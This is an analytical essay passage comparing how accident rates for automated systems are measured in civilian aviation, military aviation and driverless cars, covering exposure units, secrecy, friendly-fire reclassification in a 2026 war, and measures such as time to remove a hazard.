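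Accident rates also depend on the unit of exposure. Suppose two fleets each have one accident per million flights, but one fleet's flights last an hour and the other's last eight. Measured per hour, the long-haul fleet appears eight times safer. Flights are the better unit for accidents that happen at takeoff or landing, as most of the top accident types in IATA's 2025 data did, while hours are better for a fault that could appear at any time.

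Trends within one sector are easier to interpret, but still uncertain. Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reports that the rate of Class A mishaps per flight hour rose by 55 percent between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years, although Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the 2024 data lacked the last two months. The Pentagon set up a task force to study the problem in January 2026, by which time the annual count had fallen from 54 to 39. If flying hours and safety had both stayed the same, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. In 2025 the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, whereas Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy’s Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (2025) describes the Navy's worst rate since the mid-2010s.

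None of these figures counts automation accidents separately. They group accidents mainly by severity or by what happened, such as a tail strike or an aircraft leaving the runway, and software might contribute to either. Calculating a rate for automation accidents would require a reliable finding about the cause of every accident. IATA found that only 63 percent of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 had produced reports in line with countries' obligations. In Africa, the figure was only 19 percent. The counting rules also exclude relevant cases. For example, IATA would count the JetBlue accident of 2025 only if the aircraft had suffered major damage.

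Both sectors' accident figures can leave out mistaken shootdowns. The accident count in IATA (2025) excludes an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft shot down in a conflict zone in December 2024. Armed forces generally do not count combat losses as mishaps. Under such rules, the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 might not appear in either an airline's or a navy's accident rate.

### Aircraft lost in the Iran war

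Secrecy and changing explanations also distort military counts. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait early in the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, gave the first official explanation on 2 March. Its *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences.

Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. The *Journal* relied on unnamed officials, but a video offers some support. It shows one F-15E flying straight and level until a fairly small explosion hits it. That would fit a heat-seeking missile from a fighter, because the F-15E has no sensor to warn its crew of such a missile. CENTCOM declined to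 comment while the investigation continued.

Neither government appears to have published findings since. In September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. In December, the Associated Press still attributed the losses to air defences.

Whether the Kuwait case belongs in a count of automation accidents depends on its cause. If a missile battery's computer misclassified the jets, the case was the same kind of accident as the Patriot accidents of 2003. Automation was also involved if a pilot fired after a faulty IFF reply, but it may not have been if the pilot simply failed to check. An analyst also has to decide whether to count one accident or three, and counting three would triple any rate based on so few cases.

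On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after its pilot ejected. Iranian officials said that another US aircraft had hit it. Two days later CENTCOM largely confirmed this, blaming "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Slayton added that it was unclear whether anything had struck the F-16 directly. CENTCOM disclosed the targeting error quickly, but finding its cause may take much longer, as the Navy's findings on USS Gettysburg took almost a year.

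Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term covers the same events, so anyone who searches later records for "friendly fire" will find fewer incidents even if safety has not improved.

The total number of losses is also uncertain. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) says that researchers working for Congress reached that count for the war in May, using only open sources. By October, the count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) had reached 81. Some of the increase came from new fighting and some from late disclosures, such as the Pentagon inspector general's mid-September report on four helicopters that US forces had destroyed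 during rescue operations.

Forty-five of the 81 aircraft on the list were MQ-9 Reaper drones. The list gives no cause for these losses, so readers cannot tell how many Iran shot down and how many crashed because of a fault. It also doesn't include the number of sorties, which is needed to calculate a rate.

Unequal disclosure can distort or even reverse a comparison of accident rates. Suppose each sector has 20 automation accidents over the same exposure. If civilian investigators publish the causes of 18 and the armed forces publish the causes of only 6, civilian systems will appear to have three times the accident rate of military ones.

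### Crash reports for automated cars

Automated cars have the opposite problem, with many reports but poor data on exposure. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This rule prevents a company from leaving out a crash by arguing that the driver had just taken over, but it also brings in crashes that automation did nothing to cause, such as one in which another driver hits a stationary car from behind.

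NHTSA did not collect matching figures for how far the cars had driven with the systems on. If one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 10, the first may have worse software or ten times the mileage. It may also learn of more of its crashes, if its cars send crash data automatically and the other company hears of crashes only from customers.

Some companies publish their mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes it by city, so outsiders can calculate accident rates and compare them with those of human drivers. The crash counts still differ, because people often don't report minor crashes to the police, while a driverless fleet has to report many of them. Deaths are easier to compare, but they are rare. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it was probably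 safer than average. If its software were updated partway through, it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted.

### Comparisons that need less data

Some measures of oversight do not depend on knowing every accident or how much each system was used. They require only a well-documented case.

One measure for comparing the sectors is the time from a system's first failure to the removal of the hazard. The Air Force restricted Patriot's firing after the second shootdown, which came 10 days after the first. The FAA grounded the MAX 135 days after its first crash. Exposure still affects this measure a little, because a day of war and a day of airline service involve different amounts of flying. If coalition sorties were evenly spread, about 14,000 took place in those 10 days, while the MAX made about 200,000 flights before its grounding.

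Analysts measuring how long it took to remove a hazard also have to decide what counts as removing it. The FAA's directive to pilots after the Lion Air crash left MCAS unchanged, so it should not count. In other cases, analysts can't tell when to start measuring because of secrecy. South Africa's defence minister, for example, did not say when the pin failure abroad that preceded the Lohatla accident had happened.

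Repeat failures are another useful measure. A second accident of the same kind shows that an organisation did not remove the danger in time, however often people used the system. Deaths are also harder to conceal than near misses. But "the same kind" must be defined before repeats can be counted. The Patriot shootdowns were repeats if the category is friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles, but not if it is a single software fault, because the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

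The share of known hazards that an organisation fixes before they do harm best reflects the purpose of oversight, but it is the easiest of these measures to get wrong. Suppose an army knows of 100 hazards and fixes 95, and one of the other five kills someone. Investigators then find in the army's files that it knew about that hazard. An outsider who learns of hazards only through accidents will conclude that the army fixed none of those it knew about.

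A fair comparison of the two sectors has to start from a list of known hazards written before any accident, then follow every item on it. The NTSB's recommendations come close, since the board publishes each one with its status, but many are written after an accident. Safety privilege usually keeps the armed forces' equivalent recommendations secret, though a few military lists have become public, including Sandia's 1974 warning about seven types of nuclear weapon. None of those weapons ever detonated by accident, so an accident rate would not have shown how long the repairs took.
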